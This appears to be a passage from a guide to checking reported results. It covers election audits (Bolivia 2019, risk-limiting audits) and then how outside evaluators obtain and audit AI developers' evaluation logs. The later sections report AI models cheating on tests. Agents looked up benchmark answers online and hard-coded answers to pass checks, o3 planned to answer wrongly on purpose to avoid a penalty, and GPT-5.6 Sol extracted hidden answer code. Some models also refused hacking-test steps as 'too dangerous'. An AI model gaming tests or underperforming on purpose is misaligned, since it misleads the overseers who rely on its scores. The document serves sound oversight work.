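Other researchers still argue that the late votes were suspicious. In *Late-Arriving Votes and Electoral Fraud* (2024), Escobari and Hoover compared tables in the same voting centre and found that Morales did better at those that reported after the authority stopped publishing results. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez replied in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024) that his share was already rising with reporting time within centres, so a simple comparison of early and late tables would find a difference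 anyway. They also objected that the groups being compared were already converging, which undermines that kind of comparison.

The reanalysis did not address the OAS's other findings. The OAS had examined 4,692 of the forms most favourable to Morales and concluded that 226 came from centres where one person had filled in two or more of them. It also alleged that officials had used a hidden computer server to help Morales, according to DW's *'Overwhelming' evidence of Bolivia vote rigging* (2019). Idrobo and colleagues said explicitly that they had not shown the election to be free of fraud.

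The 226 forms were only 0.65% of the total, but Morales's lead was so close to the threshold that they could have mattered. If they held an average number of votes, all for Morales, discarding them would have reduced his lead to 9.98 points. But discarding them makes sense only if the votes were false. One person may fill in several forms because colleagues struggle with the paperwork, which might break the rules but doesn't change how anyone voted.

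CEPR's *Preliminary Analysis of the Findings of the Final Report on the OAS* audit noted that the OAS alleged forged signatures in only one of the 226 cases, and that 78% of the centres had four tables or fewer. It also found that the results at these centres closely matched those of earlier elections. This is good evidence that votes were not invented on a large scale there, though comparing the forms with the ballots would have given better evidence. CEPR's *Observing the Observers* accepted that the OAS had identified "many real problems" in how officials ran the election, but found no evidence that these problems had changed the outcome. The statistical model in Mebane (2019) estimated that some votes for Morales were fraudulent, but too few to be decisive.

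### Checking the ballots themselves

Even perfect forms cannot prove that the count was accurate. If an officer reads 30 votes for B as votes for A, every copy of the form will contain the same error, and somebody has to look at the ballots again to find it.

A risk-limiting audit checks the declared result using as few ballots as possible. Auditors examine randomly chosen ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the declared winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot, and the full count replaces the original result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the declared winner actually lost. With a limit of 10%, an audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

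The most efficient version compares individual ballots with the voting machine's record of each one. For a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark give this rule for when the audit can stop:

n ≥ [4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)] / m

Here n is the number of ballots examined and m is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. The o terms count errors that helped the winner. Recording no vote on a ballot marked for the runner-up is a one-vote error (o₁), and recording that ballot as a vote for the winner is a two-vote error (o₂). The u terms count errors that hurt the winner.

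Suppose the winner has 4,000 of 10,000 ballots and the runner-up has 3,500. The lead is 500, so m is 0.05. If the auditors find no errors, they can stop after 4.8/0.05 = 96 ballots. One o₁ error raises this to 124, and one o₂ error raises it to 236.

Where officials count by hand, they usually keep no record of each ballot for auditors to compare. Auditors can instead draw ballots at random and see how often the declared winner appears. Confirming the result takes about 120 ballots on average if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55%, and 3,860 at 52%. As in a parallel vote tabulation, the size of the electorate hardly matters. About 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008 would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's victory in the state.

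Auditing whole batches of ballots takes far more work than a newer method does. Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) calculated that the newer method would have needed only about 1,300.

The selection must be random, and observers must be able to check that it was. In Merced County, California, in 2011, each of the four people present contributed two digits to a starting number. A published formula turned that number into a list of 198 of the 7,120 ballots. All 198 matched the records, and the audit stopped.

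The audit also depends on the ballots being genuine and complete. If somebody stuffed the box, the auditors will count the false ballots again. Officials therefore need to show where the ballots have been since the vote and how many are in each box. The Carter Center's *Risk-Limiting Audits Guide* lists this chain of custody among the things for observers to examine. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has added, removed or changed ballots.

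### When to ask, recount or accuse

The right response depends on the quality of the evidence and on how many votes are at stake.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A missing station, an arithmetic error, or a figure that doesn't match its form | Ask the authority for an explanation and a correction |
| Unusual turnout, digits or late votes | Look for an innocent cause, and ask for the forms from the stations concerned |
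| Unexplained errors or missing results that together could change the outcome | Request a recount or a risk-limiting audit |
| Matching copies from rival parties that contradict the official form | Ask to inspect the original and recount that station |
| The same contradiction at many stations, mostly favouring one candidate, with no adequate explanation | State publicly that somebody altered results |
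| Proven alterations large enough to reverse the lead | State publicly that the declared outcome is wrong |

To judge whether errors could change the outcome, the checker has to know whether somebody added votes or moved them from one candidate to another. Suppose A leads by 9,000. If somebody added 5,000 fake votes for A, A still won by 4,000. If somebody moved 5,000 votes from B to A, B won by 1,000.

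A checker should not publicly claim fraud on the basis of a statistical pattern alone. Before publishing such a pattern as supporting evidence, the checker should ask someone independent to repeat the analysis, and should release the data and code with it. Idrobo and colleagues recommend that observers do this, and that they decide before an election when they will use statistics. Where the deadline for petitions is short, a checker may have to request a recount before the authority answers its questions. That is reasonable because a recount request requires only serious doubt, not the proof of deliberate action needed to accuse someone of fraud.

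## Asking AI developers for evaluation logs

Someone who wants evaluation logs from an AI developer starts in a weaker position than someone who wants polling station results, because there is usually no equivalent of election law to cite or of a party agent with a second copy. The developer can also refuse without giving a reason. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that the public could rarely see the terms of the private contracts that govern access. That autumn, several evaluators published their terms.

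### What outside evaluators receive

Most outside evaluators test the public version of a model. They give it a set of tasks and keep the transcripts, which they are free to publish. But these transcripts can't show how the developer arrived at its own score. The public version may also refuse tasks that the developer's staff could run with the safeguards switched off.

Some evaluators can test a model before its release, and OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested the model's skill at hacking and planning laboratory work, and its tendency to deceive its overseers. These evaluators choose their own methods but have little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five working days with its Astra model, and SecureBio got four. AEF-1,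 a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Confidential reviews go further. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, carried one out for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Four developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning text, and non-public information about what the model could do and how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then wrote the public report after the developers decided which non-public details it could include. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each product launch, which should reduce the time pressure.

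Embedded evaluators work inside the developer's offices or systems. The researchers who reviewed OpenAI's transcripts in August 2026 did this for six days, and more recent agreements last for weeks or months.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the London defence think tank RUSI, uses three levels to describe how much an evaluator can see. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues instead measure how much confidence an audit justifies.

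| Level | Access to the model | Records and documents |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Final answers and refusals | Basic documentation |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Raw reasoning text, the probabilities behind each word, some internal activity | Evaluation results, system settings, facts about the training data |
| AL3 (white-box) | All weights and internal activity | Training data, internal findings, design documents |

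Evaluation results first appear at AL2, but the framework has no separate entry for transcripts of past runs. An evaluator who negotiates "grey-box access" could therefore get extensive access to the model without seeing the log behind the developer's published score. Anyone who wants that log should request it explicitly.

### Why developers limit access

Developers most often cite trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company, which makes the Claude models, can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outsiders can't always repeat a company's test because doing so may require confidential techniques or computer systems that the company can't safely share.

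The concern about revealing secrets is strong for training code and model design. It is weaker for a transcript of the model attempting a task, although a transcript can reveal unreleased tools or the company's instructions to the model. Sometimes evaluators need the secret information as evidence. For example, if a developer changed its training to stop a model from cheating, an evaluator may need the details of the change to judge whether the model stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

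A related worry is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Reasoning text is especially useful for this because it includes the steps to an answer as well as the answer. The risk of distillation is a good reason for a company not to post a million reasoning transcripts online, but it hardly justifies stopping six evaluators from reading a few hundred on the company's own computers.

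Privacy matters most when the records come from real use. Test tasks seldom contain personal data, so privacy rarely justifies withholding benchmark logs. But the transcripts relevant to a claim that a model behaves well with customers are customers' conversations. The developer could strip out names, or run the evaluator's search itself and return only the number of matches. The second method protects privacy better, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the search properly and report the result accurately.

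If a model succeeds at a test of hacking or biological weapons, its transcript may contain instructions that a reader could use to cause harm. This is a sound reason to keep the full transcript from the public, but a biosecurity specialist who is checking the test has to read it. A public version can omit the instructions and keep the task's general description, the score and any refusals.

Finally, every outsider with access is a security risk. Hurel and colleagues list seven threats: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. Finished transcripts carry fewer of these risks than a live connection to the model, because nobody can steal a model's weights or alter its behaviour by reading them. The main remaining risks are that a transcript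 leaks, reveals a way around the safeguards, or helps a rival copy the model.

The RUSI report draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project. The report is a good guide to what worries developers, but its severity ratings are the participants' judgements, so they don't measure how often evaluators have caused leaks.

### Ways to share sensitive records

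Several arrangements would let evaluators see sensitive records without taking them away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team read some material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Such a reading room greatly reduces the risk of a leak, but the evaluators leave without a copy and can't prove later what they saw. They could solve this by taking a hash of each transcript, which reveals nothing about its contents.

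Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system summarise material too sensitive even for a reading room. A summary is a poor substitute for a log, since the evaluator can't tell what it leaves out. The evaluator should at least be able to pick some records at random and compare their summaries with the originals.

Hurel and colleagues base their controls on ordinary security principles, including limiting access to what each person needs to know and ending it on a set date. These limits are reasonable if the evaluator has a say in what it needs. A company that decides this alone can use "need to know" to withhold records that reflect badly on it.

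The companies and evaluators have also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams work, according to Reuters, which cited a person familiar with the talks. An observer could prevent theft, but would also learn which transcripts the evaluators found suspicious, and might make other employees less willing to speak frankly. Less intrusively, the company's devices could record which files the evaluators open, and security staff could check that record only if they suspected a leak.

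Another measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This makes sense for individuals, who can't forget one company's secrets while working at another. Applying it to whole organizations would do serious harm, because few organizations can do this work. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and it would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which it had agreements with by November. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a protocol on such periods.

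Staged release is useful for findings that are dangerous to publish only for a time. If an evaluator discovers a way around a model's safeguards, the evaluator can tell the company at once, give the full report to the board, publish the conclusion after a short delay, and add the details once the company has fixed the problem. The details need a final release date, or a company could keep them secret by never fixing the problem. A finding that a developer miscalculated a score gives attackers nothing to exploit, so it doesn't need this kind of delay.

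### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 22 September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments, one of which gives companies time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

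Anthropic chose Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. It announced the choice before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and that neither firm addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release. The arrangement gives Accenture a reason to want a report that Anthropic likes, though it doesn't mean that Faculty would soften one.

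Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

In mid-October Reuters reported that the private talks had differed from the public pledges. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. These people said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have softened in some of the talks.

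Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

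The original claims came from anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply partly confirms them, since a right to approve a new firm's report is a form of editorial control. OpenAI's reply is less conclusive, because the scope of a right to redact depends on what counts as confidential. A contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract defines every unpublished test result as confidential, the company can block almost any finding without claiming a right to approve the report.

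### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with evaluators, it dismissed three employees. CNBC (2026) reported that a spokesperson said the three had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

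Both explanations could be correct. An employee who sends an evaluator a document without permission may both break a confidentiality rule and tell the evaluator something important about safety. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the dismissals without knowing what the employees shared and what the rules allowed, and neither side's public statements settle either question.

Employees who think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired will say less, and the evaluator may never hear about a test that the company left out of its log. OpenAI has a policy that forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns and recognises their right to report to government agencies. METR and similar evaluators are not government agencies, so employees can't safely assume that this right covers talking to them. An access agreement could remove the doubt by stating what employees may tell the evaluators.

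### What the companies have signed

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

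METR has the highest of the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Requiring approval at first may help a company learn to trust a new evaluator. But it also gives the public less reason to trust reports from new evaluators, which it already knows least about, and an evaluator that hopes to move to a higher tier has an incentive to please the company.

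OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. OpenAI describes this work as mainly benefiting its own researchers, so it seems fair that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

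The table compares three of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Records | Most of what internal risk teams can see | Selected tests, safety documents, many transcripts of past runs | Selected models, training data, test results, flagged behaviour |
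| Company staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance | Staff OpenAI has approved in advance; others only after Apollo informs OpenAI |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Redaction of confidential information; limits on using what staff say |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest to a request for evaluation logs. Transluce's staff will see "a large number" of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, along with raw reasoning text from a handful of models. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Because readers will learn what Transluce requested, OpenAI can't quietly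 steer the review away from a set of logs that Transluce asked to see.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and the public report would omit any problems with that model. The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted findings, so somebody with authority will know about those problems. A better term would lift the ban when the company releases the model or the model causes an incident outside the company.

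An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement bars Apollo from publishing what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company restarted a test after a bad result. Apollo can't report the remark, but it can ask for the log of the abandoned run, which would be better evidence than the engineer's memory. If OpenAI provides neither the log nor a confirmation, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

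Critics argued that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, pointed to the company's power to approve evaluators' staff and to withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property. The article also cited a footnote in which OpenAI said METR's review would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

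OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The critics are right about the promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But a narrower pilot can be useful, because Transluce can check whether OpenAI's tests catch deception without reading anyone's Slack messages, as long as it sees enough of the right transcripts. It hopes to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

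### What to put in an access agreement

The following checklist is based on the disputes so far. Few evaluators will get everything on it, but they can use it to see what they are giving up.

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Scope | The claims under review, with the model versions, settings and dates; internal models as well as released ones |
| Selection of records | A full list of runs, from which the evaluator draws its own sample; a right to search the rest |
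| More access | A right to request further records, a deadline for the answer, and permission to publish refusals |
| Staff interviews | Private conversations with anyone who worked on the tests, including people who approach the evaluator |
| Publication | Evaluator's control of the wording; a fixed period for the company to correct errors and fix security problems |
| Redactions | A short list of permitted categories; a visible mark and a stated category for each redaction |
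| Funding | Disclosure of fees, free computing and other business between the parties; no payment that depends on the findings |
| Retaliation | No loss of access because of a finding; no penalty for staff who answer the evaluator's questions |

The selection rule deserves the most attention, because even a large set of transcripts can leave out the violations. Suppose a test had 10,000 runs and the model seriously broke its instructions in 20 of them. If the evaluator reads 500 transcripts chosen at random, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one violation. With 1,500, the chance rises to about 96%. If the company picks the transcripts, the chance could be zero in both cases. Reading 1,500 long transcripts is slow, so the evaluator should also be able to run its own searches across all 10,000 on the company's computers and read the ones that look suspicious.

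The August review shows the value of a right to request more records. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The agreement should give evaluators enough time to read the last records after they arrive.

A reader of a redacted report should be able to tell how much is missing and whether it matters. If the company removes evidence for a conclusion, the evaluator should be able to keep the conclusion in the report and say that the evidence is confidential. The agreement should also let the evaluator state whether it considers each redaction justified, as METR's agreement with Anthropic does. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full version.

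A company should have a chance to point out factual errors in an evaluator's report, because evaluators make mistakes and an unfair accusation can do real damage. The evaluator can guard against pressure to change its findings by keeping the company's comments and publishing any important ones it rejected, with its reasons.

Refusing payment from AI companies removes only part of an evaluator's financial conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic wrote in a blog post quoted by CNBC that the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies either, but it has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms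 with them.

The most valuable thing a developer can offer evaluators like these is another invitation. METR and Redwood Research, its partner in the August review, admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. An agreement can reduce this pressure, though it can't oblige the company to sign another one. It can fix the length of access in advance, limit the grounds for ending it early to matters such as a security breach, and let the evaluator publish the reason if the company ends it.

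## Checking whether evaluation logs support the reported score

An evaluator who has obtained a developer's logs can check the reported score in six steps:

1. Get a list of every run that anyone started, and test whether the list is complete.
2. Find out why the developer left any of those runs out of the score.
3. Compare the settings in the log with the published description of the test.
4. Mark a random sample of runs again.
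5. Read transcripts of successes as well as failures.
6. Recalculate the score.

Checking that the list of runs is complete comes first because a sample drawn from an incomplete list can't reveal problems in the missing runs.

### From 60% to 42%

Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 60 of 100 runs. The log contains 115 runs, and the 15 the developer dropped were all failures. The evaluator reads the 60 successes and finds that the model broke the rules of the test in 12 of them, for example by looking up the answer.

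| | Successes | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as reported | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| After restoring the 15 dropped failures | 60 | 115 | 52% |
| After also counting the 12 rule-breaking runs as failures | 48 | 115 | 42% |

The answer depends on why the developer dropped the 15 runs. If the testing computer had crashed each time before the model could finish, the developer would have been right to exclude them, and the rate would be 48 out of 100. But a run that hits a time limit is a failure under the rules of most tests. The developer should write down any reason for excluding runs before the test starts, and apply it to successful runs too.

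In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) remove incomplete runs when they prepare logs for analysis. This makes sense for studying how a model behaves, but someone checking a score should keep those runs until they know why each one stopped.

The UK AI Security Institute explained an exclusion of this kind when it tested two OpenAI models on a simulated attack against a company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. Excluding that run makes little difference to the score, since counting it as a failure would only lower the score to 92%.

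Repeating a whole test and reporting only the best result also inflates a score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success at each of 100 tasks, and the developer runs the test five times. The highest of the five scores will be about 56% on average. Every attempt in that test may be genuine and correctly marked, so the evaluator can't detect the problem without knowing about the other four tests.

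### Testing for missing runs

To test whether the log lists every run, the evaluator needs a record kept independently of the log, such as computing bills, network records or storage records. The evaluator picks items from that record at random and looks for each one in the log. METR and Redwood Research included a completeness test in their review of OpenAI's transcripts.

If a share p of the runs is missing from the log, the chance that all n sampled items will nevertheless be there is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest missing share that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding every item:

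p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If the evaluator looks for 100 items and finds them all, the missing share is probably below 3%. With 300 items, the bound is 1%. If one of the 300 is missing, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the evaluator should find out what happened to that run.

A small random sample is likely to reveal a large gap. If the developer in the example had handed over only 100 of its 115 runs, picking 20 runs at random from the computing bills and looking for them among those handed over would have had about a 95% chance of exposing the omission.

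A bound of 3% on the share of missing runs is good enough for checking most average scores. Even if 3% of the runs were missing and all of them had failed, a reported score of 60% would fall only to 58.2%. The bound is much less useful when the claim is about rare behaviour. If just 1% of the runs in a 10,000-run test were missing, those 100 runs could include every serious violation.

The calculation also assumes that every run was equally likely to be selected. A long run may generate thousands of billing entries and a short one only a few, so the evaluator should group the entries by run before drawing the sample. The independent record has to cover all the computers on which the developer could have run the test. A bill from an outside cloud provider is better evidence than a spreadsheet the developer compiled.

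A company's internal auditors could repeat this test throughout the year, because they can see bills and storage systems that outsiders rarely see. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that audits of live systems can reveal whether logging captures the relevant interactions. But internal auditors work for the company, so an outside evaluator should draw some of the samples.

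### Comparing the settings

Brundage and colleagues point out that public information about AI tests rarely includes the precise conditions. When a report does describe them well, an evaluator can compare them with the log. For a test of hacking skills, Dubois and colleagues state that they ran 40 challenges ten times each, allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run, and put no limit on the number of answers a model could submit. The log should therefore contain 400 runs, and none should have stopped at a lower token limit.

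Such limits can change a score considerably. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which hacking agents kept improving as their token budgets grew. They also note that when a time limit interrupts many runs, a slightly more efficient agent can score much higher. The evaluator should also check the tools, instructions and internet access, since a model that can search the web may find the answers there.

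A mismatch may be an honest mistake. In the UK institute's network test, a misconfiguration gave both models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended. The institute disclosed this, so readers know that the models did not have to break in from outside. Without that disclosure, 12 successes in 12 runs would have seemed to show more ability than the test measured.

### Marking a sample again

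The evaluator can begin by rerunning the developer's scorer on the saved answers to see whether it gives the same marks. This catches copying errors and inconsistent scoring, a particular risk when the scorer is an AI model. Rerunning the scorer won't catch a bad rule that it applies consistently, so somebody also has to judge the runs afresh from the instructions, the transcript and the correct answer, preferably without seeing the original mark. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the original marks from their AI judges for the airline benchmark.

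Scoring errors can lower a score as well as raise it. The same paper cites a scoring bug in one of METR's task sets that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. The evaluator should therefore count mistakes in both directions. Suppose they re-mark 200 of 2,000 runs and conclude that eight successes should have been failures and two failures should have been successes. The net difference is six runs in 200, which suggests that the score is three points too high. But the margin of error is also about three points, so the evaluator needs a larger sample before saying that the score is wrong.

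### Reading the successes

A benchmark usually scores only the final answer, so the score doesn't show whether the model reached that answer legitimately. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and shared all the logs. They used AI models to search the logs of four benchmarks for behaviour the scores did not reflect.

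In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote a plausible answer directly into their code so that it would pass the automatic checks. The search also showed that the official test software for an airline benchmark mistakenly included actual test questions in the examples it gave one type of agent. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard that agent's results.

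Scores also did not reflect how much harm a mistake could do. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details. The logs from the airline test showed agents booking flights with the wrong card. Kirgis and colleagues later found that two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar scores on that benchmark, but customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often.

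Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. This check measures how often the AI search flagged a run wrongly, but not how many cases it missed, so there may have been more than eight look-ups.

### Reading the failures

When a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, failed runs deserve the most attention, because a run that fails for a reason other than inability makes the model look safer. Dubois and colleagues got unexpectedly low scores in their hacking test. In some transcripts, the agents had declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped working halfway through. The low scores therefore partly measured the models' willingness to attack, which someone else might be able to change.

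Faults in the test environment are another common cause. In three of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40% of the tasks they failed. The agent might have failed anyway, so the evaluator can repair the fault and run the task again to find out. Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools frequently improves performance by over 10%.

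A model may also fail deliberately. The same paper quotes reasoning text in which OpenAI's o3 model planned to answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

### Choosing what to read, and using AI to read it

Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly reached a limit, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. This is a good way to find problems, but because it selects runs that look odd, the evaluator needs a separate random sample to estimate how common those problems are.

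Automated searches can cover thousands of transcripts, but simple ones often fail. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed many because the models had worded their refusals differently. Using an AI model to search can catch more varied wording, but the model sometimes reports things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring it to cite the relevant passage and comparing its verdicts with those of people who haven't seen the model's.

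People also have to check some of the runs that the AI did not flag. Suppose the AI flags 100 of 1,000 successful runs for rule-breaking, and a person confirms 75 of them. The person then reads 100 of the other 900 and finds two more violations. This suggests about 18 violations among the 900, for a total of about 93. However, that estimate is based on only two violations, and the 95% confidence interval for the 900 unflagged runs is about two to 63. If the exact rate matters, the person should spend their remaining time on unflagged runs.

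Critics object that an AI judge is another automatic scorer that has to be trusted. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task. This is plausible, and the evaluator can test it for each kind of behaviour by checking a sample by hand.

### How to count cheating

Evaluators may agree on what happened in every run and still disagree about the score. In the example, counting the 12 rule-breaking runs as failures gives a score of 42%, discarding them gives 47% (48 out of 103), and counting them as successes gives 52%.

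The choice made a much larger difference when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

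| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This makes the estimate very sensitive to the longest tasks, which are scarce. METR's January 2026 update estimated that 31 of 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. If cheating turns several of those from failures into successes, the curve may not fall to 50% until well beyond the length of the longest task.

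Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks within the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success would make sense only if the shortcut would also work outside the test, and reading a test's hidden answers wouldn't. Discarding runs with cheating biases the result if the model cheats more on tasks it finds hard. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

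METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Publishing all three was still right, because a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" could not have known how much it depended on one rule. By November, METR was describing such capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

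OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June post. METR says it did not change any conclusions in response to their review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Making later changes detectable

A developer can remove much of the doubt about whether anybody has changed its logs by keeping them differently from the start.

In an append-only log, people can add new entries but can't alter or delete old ones. If a scorer makes a mistake, the developer adds a correction and the original mark stays visible. Each entry can also carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The signature shows whose system created the entry.

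The log entries can be linked by hashes, which are short strings computed from each entry's contents. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one. If somebody changes the entry for run 40, its hash will no longer match the copy stored with run 41.

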